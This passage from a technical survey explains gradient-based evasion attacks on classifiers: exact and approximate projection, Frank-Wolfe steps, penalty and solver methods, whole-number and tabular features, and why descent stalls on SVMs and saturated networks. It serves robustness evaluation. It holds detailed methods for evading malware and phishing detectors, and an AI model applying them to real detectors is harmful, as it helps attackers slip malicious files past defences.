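In the same experiments, a smaller feasible set helped Auto-PGD against a vision transformer on ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every input that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find evading inputs that existed for at least 15% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited search. On another ImageNet network, running the attack five times instead of once halved a 4-point gap. The shape of the feasible set affects the path of the descent even when the projection is exact.

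### The ℓ2 ball with the pixel range

For an ℓ2 bound with a pixel range, the exact projection multiplies every proposed change by a common factor, clips the changes so that each pixel stays in range, and adjusts the factor until the clipped change has length ε. There is no simple formula for the factor, but a one-dimensional search finds it quickly. With the same x, u and ε as before, the factor is 0.968 and the projection is (1.0, 0.887).

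Many attacks also use two separate operations for ℓ2. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, recommend clipping to the pixel range first and then rescaling, and claim only that this yields a feasible point. In the example, this order gives (0.997, 0.888), almost the exact answer. Rescaling first and then clipping gives (1.0, 0.722), a change of length 0.24 where the bound allows 0.4. The order matters because, as with ℓ1, any change that clipping removes at the end can't be reallocated to the other features.

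### Features that may only increase

Biggio and colleagues only allow keywords to be added in their PDF experiments, so no keyword count can fall below its original value. They also cap each count at 100. The same ball-and-box formula applies, except that a feature keeps its original value if the proposed change would decrease it.

Suppose three counts start at (2, 5, 0), a step would move them to (6, 3, 3), and the attacker may add at most 4 keywords. The second count cannot fall, so it stays at 5. The other two would rise by 4 and 3, and subtracting λ = 1.5 from each increase brings the total to 4. The projection is (4.5, 5, 1.5). Projecting onto the ball first would use a third of a keyword of the limit on the forbidden decrease, which clipping would then undo.

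Counts must be whole numbers, however, and these do not form a convex set. In this example, (5, 5, 1) and (4, 5, 2) are both feasible and equally close to the proposed point. Biggio and colleagues suggest avoiding this choice by moving directly between whole-number points. Their method selects the neighbour of the current point that lowers the objective and whose change best matches the descent direction.

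Digital images raise a milder version of the problem, because each colour value must be a multiple of 1/255. Lin and colleagues noticed that rounding could turn a successful attack into a failed one. They kept the search continuous, but at each iteration they also rounded and clipped a copy of the image. They counted a success only if the network misclassified this copy. They also chose bounds that were multiples of 1/255, so that the limits were valid colour values.

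### Distances without a cheap projection

Under an ℓ0 bound of k, a nearest allowed point is easy to find by keeping the k largest changes and canceling the rest. However, this rule can stop the search from making progress. Suppose k = 1, the first feature has already changed by 0.5, and each step would change the second by 0.1. The projection cancels the second change every time, so it never accumulates, even if changing the second feature is the only way to evade the classifier.

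Projecting onto an ellipsoid, which is convex, takes only a little more work than projecting onto an ℓ2 ball. *Frame the adversary* (2026) considers changes δ that satisfy δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M weights some directions of change more heavily than others. For symmetric M, the nearest point is (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. In coordinates aligned with the axes of the ellipsoid, this divides each component by 1 + 2λμᵢ, where μᵢ is the weight along that axis. Only the number λ remains to be found. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary rescaling.

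For other ℓp distances, which raise each change to the power p before adding, the projection may have no formula even for a single feature. With p = 8, a proposed change of size a becomes the w that solves w + 8λw⁷ = a, and this equation must be solved numerically for every feature at every trial value of λ. Liang and colleagues conclude that existing PGD methods do not apply to such distances. This is too strong for p above 1, where the ball is convex and a nested search would find the one nearest point, although the search would make every step slower.

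The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a distribution of brightness and measures how much brightness has to move between pixels, and how far. Shifting a digit one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, though it is large in every ℓp distance. Computing the distance requires finding the transport plan with the least total movement, which is a table of how much brightness goes from each pixel to every pixel. For a 784-pixel image, this table has 614,656 entries. The Wasserstein ball is convex, but projecting onto it means optimising the image and the plan together. Adding an entropy term to the transport problem makes it practical to compute an approximate projection.

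Projection is even harder for perceptual distances, which compare two images by the ℓ2 distance between the internal activations they produce in a trained network such as AlexNet. These distances are meant to match human judgement better than pixel differences do. The set of images within a given perceptual distance of the original image is generally not convex, and finding the nearest image in that set requires optimising through a neural network, which is as difficult as the original attack.

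Perceptual PGD, from earlier work on perceptual attacks, approximates the projection by linearising the problem around the current image and then projecting. Liang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 5,000 validation images, and it fooled the network on at most 38.5% of them. They had good reason to think the true figure was close to 100%, because on the 85 images for which they searched for the smallest evading change, that change was always far below the bound. An evaluator who used only Perceptual PGD would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

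### Frank-Wolfe steps

Another approach chooses steps that cannot leave the set. The Frank-Wolfe method looks for the point s of the feasible set at which a linear approximation of the score is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

s = the z in S that minimises ∇g(x_t)·z

x_{t+1} = (1 − γ)x_t + γs, with γ between 0 and 1

If S is convex, the line segment from x_t to s lies inside S, so no projection is necessary. For the ℓ∞ ball, s differs from the original input by ε in every feature, in the direction opposite to the sign of the gradient. For the ℓ2 ball, s lies at distance ε from the original input in the direction opposite to the gradient, so if the score is linear, a single step with γ = 1 reaches the best point in the ball.

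For the ℓ1 ball, s changes only the feature with the steepest gradient, by the full ε. After t steps from the original, the attack has altered at most t features, so progress is slow on an image with thousands of features. This may explain why more advanced variants perform substantially better in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), especially under ℓ1 bounds. When pixels must also stay within their valid range, the best ℓ1 step is spread over several features, and Croce and Hein use this fact in designing their own steps.

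Frank-Wolfe steps are particularly convenient for ℓp balls with p above 1, because the point s always has a simple formula, even when the projection does not. Each feature changes in the direction opposite to its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1/7 for p = 8 and 2 for p = 1.5. The method does not help with perceptual distances, because the straight line between two allowed images may pass through images that exceed the bound.

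### Leaving the ball for a time

Clipping to an ℓ∞ ball costs almost nothing, yet Lin and colleagues removed it from the search. They argue that the gradient takes no account of the clipping that follows. It may keep pushing pixels past their limits when the evading inputs within the bound lie in another direction. Their attack, Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), lets the image leave the ball and penalises it for doing so. If a pixel's overrun is the amount by which it exceeds its upper or lower limit, the attack minimises

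w · L + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns)

Here L is a classification loss that falls to almost zero once the network assigns the attacker's target class, and w sets the balance between L and the penalty for leaving the ball. The penalty squares the input's distance outside the ball, so its derivative is twice that distance, and the pull back towards the ball grows as the input moves further out.

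The penalty introduced local minima of its own, in which most pixels were within their limits and a few were far outside. Lin and colleagues therefore added a second, wider limit, which tightens as the attack proceeds. Whenever the image is outside this limit, the attack halves w, which gives the penalty more weight. The attack still clips the image before testing it on the network, but continues the search from the unclipped version.

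On the same networks and with the same classification loss, CGD found on average 0.3 to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD and took 11 to 19% less time. The paper also reports gains of up to 13.6% on ImageNet, but that comparison used Auto-PGD with older losses. With the same loss, the advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, defence and bound. The attacks also succeeded on different images. In 10,000 attempts against one CIFAR-10 defence, CGD alone found an average of 199 adversarial examples, and Auto-PGD alone found 165.

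This small gain is hard to attribute to the penalty alone, because CGD also uses the size of the gradient, while Auto-PGD uses only its sign. Lin and colleagues also tuned the wider limit separately for each defence, whereas Auto-PGD has nothing to tune except the number of iterations. Their results do support running both attacks and counting an input as robust only if both fail.

Croce and Hein use a simpler way to leave the ball. Their strongest ℓ1 attack spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in a ball of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the allowed ball of radius ε. At each change, it projects the image onto the smaller ball. The best inputs tend to lie on edges and corners of the feasible set, which take many steps to find from inside. In a larger ball, the same inputs are interior points and movement is easier. This schedule improved on their attack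 with a fixed radius, and every projection is still exact. Penalties have also long been used to find the smallest change that evades the classifier, where the distance is part of the objective.

### A general constrained solver

Liang and colleagues solve the whole problem with PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation. It requires no projection, only a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere. At each iteration, it estimates the problem's curvature from earlier gradients and searches for a direction that improves the objective and reduces any constraint violation.

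Each iteration takes more computation as the number of constraints grows, and the pixel range alone gives a CIFAR-10 image 6,144 of them. Liang and colleagues therefore combine these into one. They put the amount by which each pixel falls outside its limits into a vector and require the vector's ℓ2 length to be zero, which is true only if every pixel is within its limits. The combined constraint is not differentiable everywhere, which many solvers can't handle but PyGRANSO can. In their example, combining the constraints saved many iterations and much time.

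When PyGRANSO stops, it reports how far the final input is outside the feasible set (the constraint violation) and estimates how close the input is to a point where no small allowed move would improve the objective to first order (the stationarity estimate). PGD usually stops after a fixed number of steps and does not show whether more would have helped. However, projection guarantees a feasible result, while PyGRANSO accepts small violations. Liang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.01. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, this would let a single pixel exceed its limit by a third of the bound, so a strict evaluation should check the final input separately.

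On the usual distances, the solver roughly matched Auto-PGD when both used the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under an ℓ2 bound was 81.02% with the solver and 81.06% with Auto-PGD. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it was 68.20% with the solver and 67.71% with Auto-PGD. When the solver used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound was 88.71%, only slightly below the 90.81% accuracy on unmodified images. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the steep gradients of cross-entropy, which make the solver give the constraints too little weight. The solver was also about ten times slower than Auto-PGD.

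The solver takes longer but works better for distances that projection handles badly. In the ImageNet-100 test with a perceptual bound, it succeeded on every image without violating the constraint. The best earlier attack, which uses a penalty, succeeded on 97%.

For ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 there were no earlier attacks to compare with, so Liang and colleagues compared results from two runs of the same solver. They first used it to find the smallest evading change to each image, then ran a maximum-confidence attack with the bound set at 0.8 or 1.2 times the size of that change. Almost no attack should succeed at 0.8 times, and robust accuracy was 98.33% for ℓ1.5 and 93.33% for ℓ8. At 1.2 times, every attack should succeed, because the first search had already found an evading input within the bound. Robust accuracy was 1% for ℓ8 but 13% for ℓ1.5, which means the solver failed to find a known evading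 input for those images. A good stationarity estimate could not have ruled out this failure, because a bad local minimum is also a stationary point.

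## Steps that depart from the gradient

The update x − η∇g(x) moves each feature in proportion to its entry in the gradient. For a small step, this is the best direction only if we measure the step's size in ℓ2. Under another distance, near the limits of the pixel range, or on integer features, a different step lowers the score further and needs less correction by the projection.

### The steepest step under each norm

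Near the current point, a change δ alters the score by about w·δ, where w = ∇g(x). The steepest step of size η makes this product as negative as possible, as a Frank-Wolfe step does over the whole feasible set:

minimise w·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ η

An ℓ∞ limit lets each feature move by up to η, independently of the others. Moving feature i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's gradient entry. This change is lowest when the feature moves the full η against the sign of wᵢ. The steepest step is therefore −η sign(w), which lowers the score by η times the sum of all |wᵢ|.

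Under ℓ2, w·δ is the product of the lengths of w and δ and the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when δ points opposite to w, which gives δ = −ηw/‖w‖₂, the step in Algorithm 1.

Under ℓ1, the absolute changes to the features sum to at most η. Changing feature i by one unit lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the whole change should go to the feature with the largest |wᵢ|.

For the gradient (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) and η = 1, the steps are:

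| Norm | Steepest step | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | −1.4 |
| ℓ2 | (0.23, −0.79, 0.57) | −0.88 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.7 |

The sign step is better suited to an ℓ∞ bound, but it isn't better in general, because a size of 1 allows much more movement under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1. Suppose the score is linear with this gradient and no feature may change by more than 0.1. The best point is the corner of the feasible set where every feature has moved by 0.1. Sign steps of 0.05 reach it in two iterations. Steps of ℓ2 length 0.05 need nine, because they move the first feature by only 0.011 at a time. On an image with thousands of pixels, an attack that takes only a few such steps would leave pixels with small gradients well short of the bound.

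### The ℓ1 step inside the pixel range

The single-feature step has little effect when it brightens a pixel that is already almost white. Croce and Hein therefore add the pixel range to the minimisation and set the step size to the full budget ε. To solve it, they rank the features by |wᵢ|, largest first, and move each in turn to the end of its range in the descent direction until the changes add up to ε.

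If the gradient is the same, the pixels are at (0.5, 0.3, 0.6) and ε = 0.8, the second pixel falls by 0.3 to black and the third rises by 0.4 to white. The remaining 0.1 of ε goes to the first pixel. Together, these changes lower the score by 0.43, whereas changing only the second pixel would lower it by 0.21.

To find out how many features such a step changes, Croce and Hein assume that pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each pixel then has room to move by 0.5 on average, so the budget should last for roughly 2ε pixels. For ε up to (d − 1)/2, they prove that

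expected number of changed features ≥ (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The step changes more than m features if the first m have less than ε of room between them. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities of this event for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d − 1. For m up to ε, the probability is 1 (ignoring an event of probability zero), because no pixel has more than 1 unit of room. For m between ε and 2ε, it is at least ½, because the total room of m pixels has a median of m/2. Adding these terms and dropping the rest gives at least the stated bound.

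At ε = 12, the bound is 18.5 and the exact expectation is about 24.7. An ℓ1 attack should therefore change more than one pixel at a time, though these numbers are only a guide because real photographs are not uniform noise.

Progress is slow even when each step changes 25 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all features per step, each by the same amount. It then periodically resets this number to two-thirds of the number of features in which the best input found so far differs from the original. Towards the end of a run, it changes an average of close to 2ε features per step.

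Changing a fixed number of features per step instead is risky because the best number varies between networks. Croce and Hein ran Tramèr and Boneh's attack on 12 networks with five settings for the share of features changed per step. The 1% setting worked best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. On one network, the measured robust accuracy was 19.7% with the 1% setting and 64.4% with the 10% setting.

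### Whole-number features

For whole-number features such as keyword counts, the neighbour rule of Biggio and colleagues selects the feasible neighbour whose change aligns best with −∇F, and the attack moves there only if F decreases. This check is needed because changing a feature by a whole unit may overshoot a minimum.

If every neighbour differs from the current point by one unit in a single feature, the best-aligned neighbour is the one with the largest gradient entry among the moves the constraints allow. Choosing this neighbour is then the same as taking the steepest ℓ1 step of length exactly 1.

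An alternative to the neighbour rule is to compute F at every neighbour. With 100 counts that can go up or down, this takes up to 200 evaluations per step, while the neighbour rule needs one gradient and one evaluation. However, trying every neighbour can find moves that the gradient ranks too low. Take F(x) = 2(x₁ − 0.3)² − 0.5x₂ at (0, 0), where F is 0.18 and the gradient is (−1.2, −0.5). The gradient ranks raising x₁ first, but this increases F to 0.98. Raising x₂ would reduce it to −0.32. An attack that stops after the first rejected move misses this, but one that works down the ranking until a move reduces F would find it. Working down the ranking needs as many evaluations as trying every neighbour only when few or no moves help.

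Running a continuous attack and rounding the result once at the end takes even less computation, but rounding can break a constraint or undo the evasion. In the earlier example with three keyword counts and at most four additions, the projection was (4.5, 5, 1.5). Rounding both fractions up uses five additions, which exceeds the limit, and rounding both down uses only three. With 100 counts, rounding to the nearest whole number can shift the input by up to 50 in ℓ1 distance, without accounting for the effect on the score.

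### Counts that can only rise

Suppose ∇F = (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) and the attacker can only increase the counts. The second entry is the largest, but the attacker would have to decrease that count to lower F. Raising the third count by 1 should lower F by about 0.5, and raising the first by 1 should lower it by about 0.2. The attack therefore raises the third count by 1 and keeps the change if F falls.

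If F is linear, the gradient is the same after the move, so the third count remains the best one to increase until it reaches its cap. The attack then increases the first. With all counts starting at 0, caps of 3 and a budget of 5, it adds three units to the third count and two to the first, which lowers F by 1.9. No other allocation lowers F more, because every unit uses the same amount of the budget and the attack always takes the largest reduction available. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 step fills features in the same order. Restricting the attack to whole numbers does not weaken it here, because the caps and the budget are whole numbers.

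Biggio and colleagues observed this behaviour when they attacked a linear SVM that detects malicious PDF files. The count of the keyword /Linearized was usually the first feature to rise. For a curved score, the gradient changes after each move, so the attack may switch to another feature long before the current one reaches its cap.

### When no single change helps

Let two features take only the values 0 and 1, with

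F = 1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3x₁x₂

At (0, 0), F is 1. Raising either feature alone increases F to 1.5, but raising both reduces it to −1. The neighbour rule therefore stops at (0, 0), as does an attack that tries every change to a single feature. If the distance bound allows two changes, (0, 0) is a bad local minimum.

A run that starts at (0, 0) would still be stuck there if fractional values were allowed, because both gradient entries are 0.5 and the features can't go below 0. But the attack could then start elsewhere, such as at (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is (−1, −1) and descent leads to (1, 1).

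In other cases, the restriction to whole numbers is the only obstacle. The function F = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 3(x₁ − x₂)² is convex, so continuous descent has no bad local minima. From (0, 0), it raises both features together and reaches (1, 1), where F is −1. Raising only one feature increases F from 1 to 3, so a discrete attack that changes one feature at a time never leaves the start.

Trying pairs of changes solves both examples. But with 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to try at every step, and escaping some traps requires three or more changes at once.

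### Searching along a line

Moving one unit per gradient computation is slow when the best move is 50 units in the same direction. SecML, the software library of Biggio's group in Cagliari, has a solver that searches along a line at each iteration to save gradient computations (Biggio, Demontis and Melis, *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_ls*).

Biggio's solver in *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls* computes the gradient and sets an entry to zero if its feature is already at a limit and the step would cross it. Under an ℓ1 bound, it keeps only the remaining entry with the largest absolute value, so it normally changes one feature at a time. Under an ℓ2 bound, it moves all the remaining features together. For counts that can only rise, the user sets each lower limit to the original value. If the gradient is (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) and all counts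 are at their original values, the solver discards the second entry and, under an ℓ1 bound, raises only the third count.

If even the shortest step would exceed the distance bound, the solver projects the step's endpoint back within the bound and searches toward the projected point. Under ℓ1, this lets it move along the surface of the ball, reducing the change to one feature so that it can change another more.

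The line search in Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.line_search.c_line_search_bisect* works on a grid, with a spacing of 1 for counts. It doubles the step until the score starts to rise or the point becomes infeasible. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two steps. Finally, it compares both ends of the remaining interval with the starting point, and stays at the starting point if neither end has a lower score.

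Suppose the score is linear, a count starts at 0 with a cap of 100, and the distance bound is too large to matter. The search tries steps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, which exceeds the cap. It then tries 96, 112, 104, 100, 102 and 101. It settles on 100 after 14 trial steps and one gradient, whereas unit steps would have required 100 gradients.

*Line Search for Convex Minimization* (Orseau and Hutter, 2023) describes bisection as a normally gradient-based method for functions with a single minimum along the line. SecML avoids the extra gradients by evaluating the score again a tenth of a grid step further on to see whether it is still falling. But a neural network's score may have several minima along a line, so when the search doubles its step from 4 to 8, it can skip an evading input at 5 or 6.

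A line search doesn't help with the two-feature traps either, since every point it tries lies along one feature. In the first trap, the solver stops because it has no permitted direction left. It would log a "flat region", although the score there is not flat.

### Attacks on tabular data

Most recent work on discrete features concerns tabular data, such as loan applications or network traffic records. According to the systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 13 of 19 gradient attacks on such data adapt methods designed for images.

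Tables also contain categories, which networks often receive as a one-hot code, a group of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. Changing the category from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) alters two entries, so changing only one entry never produces a valid code. Every change of category also has an ℓ2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that much smaller changes to numerical features can have the same effect on the model. A bound suited to numerical features may therefore rule out any change of category, and a bound that permits such changes may allow implausibly large changes to the numerical features.

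*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sign step to tabular data. Its attack, TabPGD, moves each numerical feature by the same fraction of its range, so a feature that spans thousands takes larger steps than one that spans ten. This is the steepest step if we measure distance as the largest change in any feature relative to its range. For categorical features, TabPGD sums the gradients over all iterations and selects the category with the largest total.

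TabPGD also rounds whole-number features at every iteration. Plain rounding to the nearest integer would cancel any step shorter than half a unit. In the experiments, each step was 1/3,000 of a feature's range, so every step would be cancelled on features with a range below 1,500. An attack can avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy of the input, as Lin and colleagues did for pixel values.

On a phishing-detection dataset, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how often attacks produced inputs that both fooled the network and satisfied logical rules mined from the data. Before any repair, their attack succeeded on 77.7% of inputs and PGD on 3.3%. After a constraint solver repaired violations, the rates were 87.6% and 67.1%. They attribute the advantage mainly to how their attack handles different kinds of features and to the smaller number of features it changes during repair, but the comparison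 does not separate the two effects.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead describes an attack, CAPGD, that repairs the input after every step. If one column must equal a formula of other columns, CAPGD recomputes that column. Removing this repair made a clear difference on only one of four datasets, a credit-scoring dataset on which one network's robust accuracy was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

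Evaluations still differ in how strictly they enforce such rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD to test networks pretrained to classify new tables from a few labelled rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simpler PGD variant that can change every feature and doesn't enforce feature types, so a successful attack may produce an impossible row.

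*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a testing tool that rounds integers and restores one-hot codes after the perturbation. AURORA also gives less weight to attacks that move the input implausibly far, and penalizes invalid categories. This prevents impossible inputs from making a classifier look weak, but it can also overstate the classifier's robustness, because a low-weighted attack doesn't show whether a better attack would have found a valid evading input.

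Simonetto and colleagues' results on a fourth dataset, of botnet traffic with 756 features and 360 constraints, show how large that error can be. All five networks kept their accuracy of 95.1% to 97.8% under every gradient attack. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate inputs, reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 0% and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. With ten times as many iterations, MOEVA also reduced the second network and a third to 0%. The evaluation counts an invalid input as a failed attack, so the gradient attacks may have changed labels but broken constraints, or may not have changed labels at all.

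## Why descent stops at points that do not evade

On the botnet data, the constraints may have caused the failures. But descent can also stop too early when there is one continuous feature and nothing to round or repair. Take the score

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²) + 0.1

This has the form of an RBF SVM score with γ = 1, a malicious training sample at 0, a legitimate one at 3, and b = 0.1. The score is negative between about 1.66 and 4.52, so inputs in that range evade the classifier. Malicious inputs at 0.1 and −0.1 both score about 1.09, and both are less than 1.8 from the evading range.

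At an input of 0.1 the gradient is −0.20, so descent moves right. With steps of length 0.1, the input crosses the boundary on the 16th step and reaches 3, where the score is −0.90, on the 29th. At an input of −0.1 the gradient is +0.20, so descent moves left, away from the legitimate sample. The score falls at every step but never becomes negative, because both exponentials shrink towards 0 and leave the constant 0.1. The two inputs are on opposite sides of a peak in the score just left of 0, and the gradient contains no information about what lies on the other side.

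### Flat regions, valleys and edges

Without a distance bound, the run to the left ends in a flat region. The gradient is 0.0007 at −3 and 0.0000009 at −4. An attack that subtracts η∇g with η = 0.1 needs about 60 steps to reach −2, about 2,600 to reach −3 and about 1.5 million to reach −4. Algorithm 1 uses steps of fixed length, so it doesn't slow down. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and the corrected stopping test, it stops at −3.8 because the score has almost stopped changing, but that point is not a minimum because the score is still falling slightly.

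A second malicious training sample at −4 adds exp(−(x + 4)²) to the score and creates a true local minimum at −2. The run from −0.1 now ends there, with a score of 0.137 and the nearest training sample 2 away. More steps won't help, because the score rises in both directions.

With the original score and a distance bound of 2, the input may move between −2.1 and 1.9. Descent pushes it to −2.1, where the score is 0.112, and the projection undoes every further step. The evading inputs between 1.66 and 1.9 are also within the bound, but the attack never gets near them. The gradient at −2.1 is 0.05, so the score is not flat. On a convex feasible set S, projected descent stays at x whenever

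∇g(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every z in S

Descent can stop at a point that does not evade because no small feasible move from there lowers the score to first order. An evaluator who looks for stalled runs by checking for tiny gradients would miss such a point.

A stationary point on the edge need not be a minimum either. Let g(x) = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂², with the start at (0, 0) and an ℓ2 bound of 1. The gradient is (−1, −2x₂), and its second entry is zero at the start, so the attack moves straight to (1, 0) and stays there with a score of 0.1. The point (0.5, 0.87) is also on the edge and scores about −0.15. Sliding along the edge from (1, 0) would lower the score, but for small moves the drop is proportional to the square of the distance, and the gradient measures only first-order changes. If the attack starts at (0, 0.001) instead, the second feature grows with each step, and a long enough run evades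 the classifier. This is one reason to use random starts, which are now routine in attacks on deep networks.

Biggio and colleagues use "flat region" and "local minimum" almost interchangeably, but the difference matters for choosing a remedy. Longer steps can carry an input across a flat region if the score slopes the right way. They are less dependable at a local minimum, and at the edge of the allowed region the projection cancels them.

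### Where training leaves the score free

Biggio and colleagues explain why these stopping points tend to lie far from the data. Training fits the score to make few errors on the training samples, so the score can take almost any value in regions without samples. They add that many classifiers estimate the probability of a class given the input, which does not depend on how common such inputs are. A small training set worsens the problem because it leaves more of the space empty.

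In the one-feature example, the constant b determines the label of every distant input. Changing b from 0.1 to −0.1 still leaves both training samples correctly classified, but the run to the left now evades the classifier at about −1.52, even though there is no legitimate sample on that side. This happens because the decision boundary now encloses the malicious sample, so the attack can evade by moving far enough in either direction. When b is 0.1, the boundary encloses the legitimate sample instead, and the attack has to move towards that sample. Biggio and colleagues plot the same contrast in two dimensions.

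An evading input in a region with no data is still a valid result for a designer who attacks their own classifier. It is less useful to an attacker who has only an imitation of the target, because two classifiers that label the data the same way may label inputs differently where there is no data. This is why Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term.

### Saturated networks

Neural networks with a sigmoid output have flat regions for another reason. The output unit passes an inner score h through the sigmoid to produce the output g. At h = 10, g is 0.99995 and the slope factor g(1 − g) is about 0.000045, about 5,500 times smaller than on the boundary. Biggio and colleagues reported that descent on their networks essentially stopped after a few iterations for most malicious samples, which made the networks look much more robust than the SVMs. They attributed this to flat regions, whereas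 Severi and Oprea thought a local minimum was the most likely cause.

Algorithm 1 still takes full-length steps here, but judging by the formulas, its run could end early. Suppose that h starts at 10 and its gradient has length 1 everywhere. Subtracting η∇g with η = 0.1 would lower h by only 0.0000045 at first, and the attack would need about 220,000 steps to bring h to 0. Normalised steps of length 0.1 each lower h by 0.1, so 100 are enough. However, the first of these lowers g by only 0.0000048. If the tolerance in the stopping test is 0.00001, the loop ends after that step, with 99 still needed.

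Rounding can also stop the run. A computer rounds 1 + e⁻ʰ to exactly 1 once h exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. The computed output is then exactly 1 and its gradient is exactly 0, so the gradient cannot be normalised.

Normalising also does not correct for saturated hidden units. Each hidden unit has its own slope factor, which is about 0.105 if the unit's inner value is 2 and 0.000045 if it is 10. If the weights are equal, a unit at 2 therefore has about 2,300 times as much influence on the direction of the step as a unit at 10. If evasion requires switching off the unit at 10, the attack makes almost no progress.

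This explanation follows from the gradient formula and the algorithm, not from experimental results. Biggio and colleagues did not report whether the stopping test, rounding or the direction of the steps ended their runs.

### RBF SVMs with narrow kernels

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often descent fails against RBF SVMs. They used digits from MNIST and USPS and emails from Spambase. An attack succeeded if it changed the label within 30 steps. The main experiments had no distance bound, but Han and Rubinstein chose the 30-step limit because longer runs changed the images enough for a person to notice.

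They varied the kernel precision γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For SVMs that separate "3"s from "4"s in MNIST, they found:

| γ | Accuracy | Success, 3 to 4 | Success, 4 to 3 | "3" support vectors with a "4" support vector within 2/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
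| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Accuracy hardly changes while the attack goes from always succeeding to almost always failing. Against linear SVMs, the same attack succeeded every time.

Han and Rubinstein call this drop a phase transition, a term that suits some of their results better than others. The success rate for turning a "1" into a "2" fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. On Spambase, the success rate for making spam pass as legitimate fell much more gradually, from 41.8% to 13.3% as γ rose from 0.2 to 100.

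Their explanation is that descent makes an input less like its own class without necessarily making it more like the other. With an RBF kernel, this depends strongly on γ. Suppose an input is at distance 3 from a malicious support vector and 9 from a legitimate one, with equal weights. At γ = 0.01, the legitimate sample contributes about 1.5 times as much to the gradient as the malicious one. At γ = 0.5, the malicious sample contributes more than 10¹⁵ times as much. The attack then moves directly away from the malicious sample, and the gradient contains practically no information about where the legitimate one is, even after normalisation.

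Han and Rubinstein also derive the value of γ at which descent reverses direction in a single feature. In the same example, suppose both samples exceed the input in some feature, the malicious one by 1 and the legitimate one by 2. The two contributions cancel at γ = ln 2/(81 − 9), or about 0.0096. Descent raises the feature towards both samples when γ is below that value, and lowers it away from both when γ is above it.

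The last column of the table is the paper's proposed measure for predicting vulnerability without running an attack. It is the percentage of support vectors in one class that have a support vector of the other class within 2/√γ, the distance at which the kernel is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. If few support vectors have an opposing one that close, there is a gap between the classes in which descent gets stuck. The measure follows the success rate well in the table, but it can be badly wrong. For turning a "1" into a "0" on USPS at γ = 0.06, it was 98.3%, but the attack succeeded only 8.0% of the time.

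The 5.3% success rate at γ = 0.5 means that descent rarely found an evading input in 30 steps, not that the SVM is robust. Without a distance bound, an evading input always exists, since any "4" that the SVM labels correctly qualifies. The experiment does not show how close the nearest one was. When Han and Rubinstein limited the total change and the change to each pixel, success for "3" to "4" fell from 100% to 34.5% at γ = 0.01, but only from 14.8% to 12.5% at γ = 0.125. The size of the allowed change was therefore not the main obstacle for the narrower kernel.

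### A different direction at the same cost

The multiclass experiments give more direct evidence that the attack was at fault. Against SVMs for all ten digits, Han and Rubinstein's baseline attack lowers the highest class score, f₁, and ignores the others. On two MNIST models with γ = 0.5, it succeeded on 24.4% and 23.7% of images. They then followed the gradient of the quotient f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score:

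x_{t+1} = x_t − ε_t ∇(f₁/f₂)

Here ε_t is the step size. The quotient attack succeeded on every image tested, on five models with the same γ. The average ℓ1 change was between 17.4 and 18.1, about the same as in the baseline's successful runs. Every image tested therefore had an evading input at a modest distance, and the 24% result was due to the weakness of the baseline attack. The quotient attack also succeeded every time at other values of γ between 0.01 and 10, so narrowing the kernel had not protected these models against it.

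The quotient rule shows where the improvement comes from:

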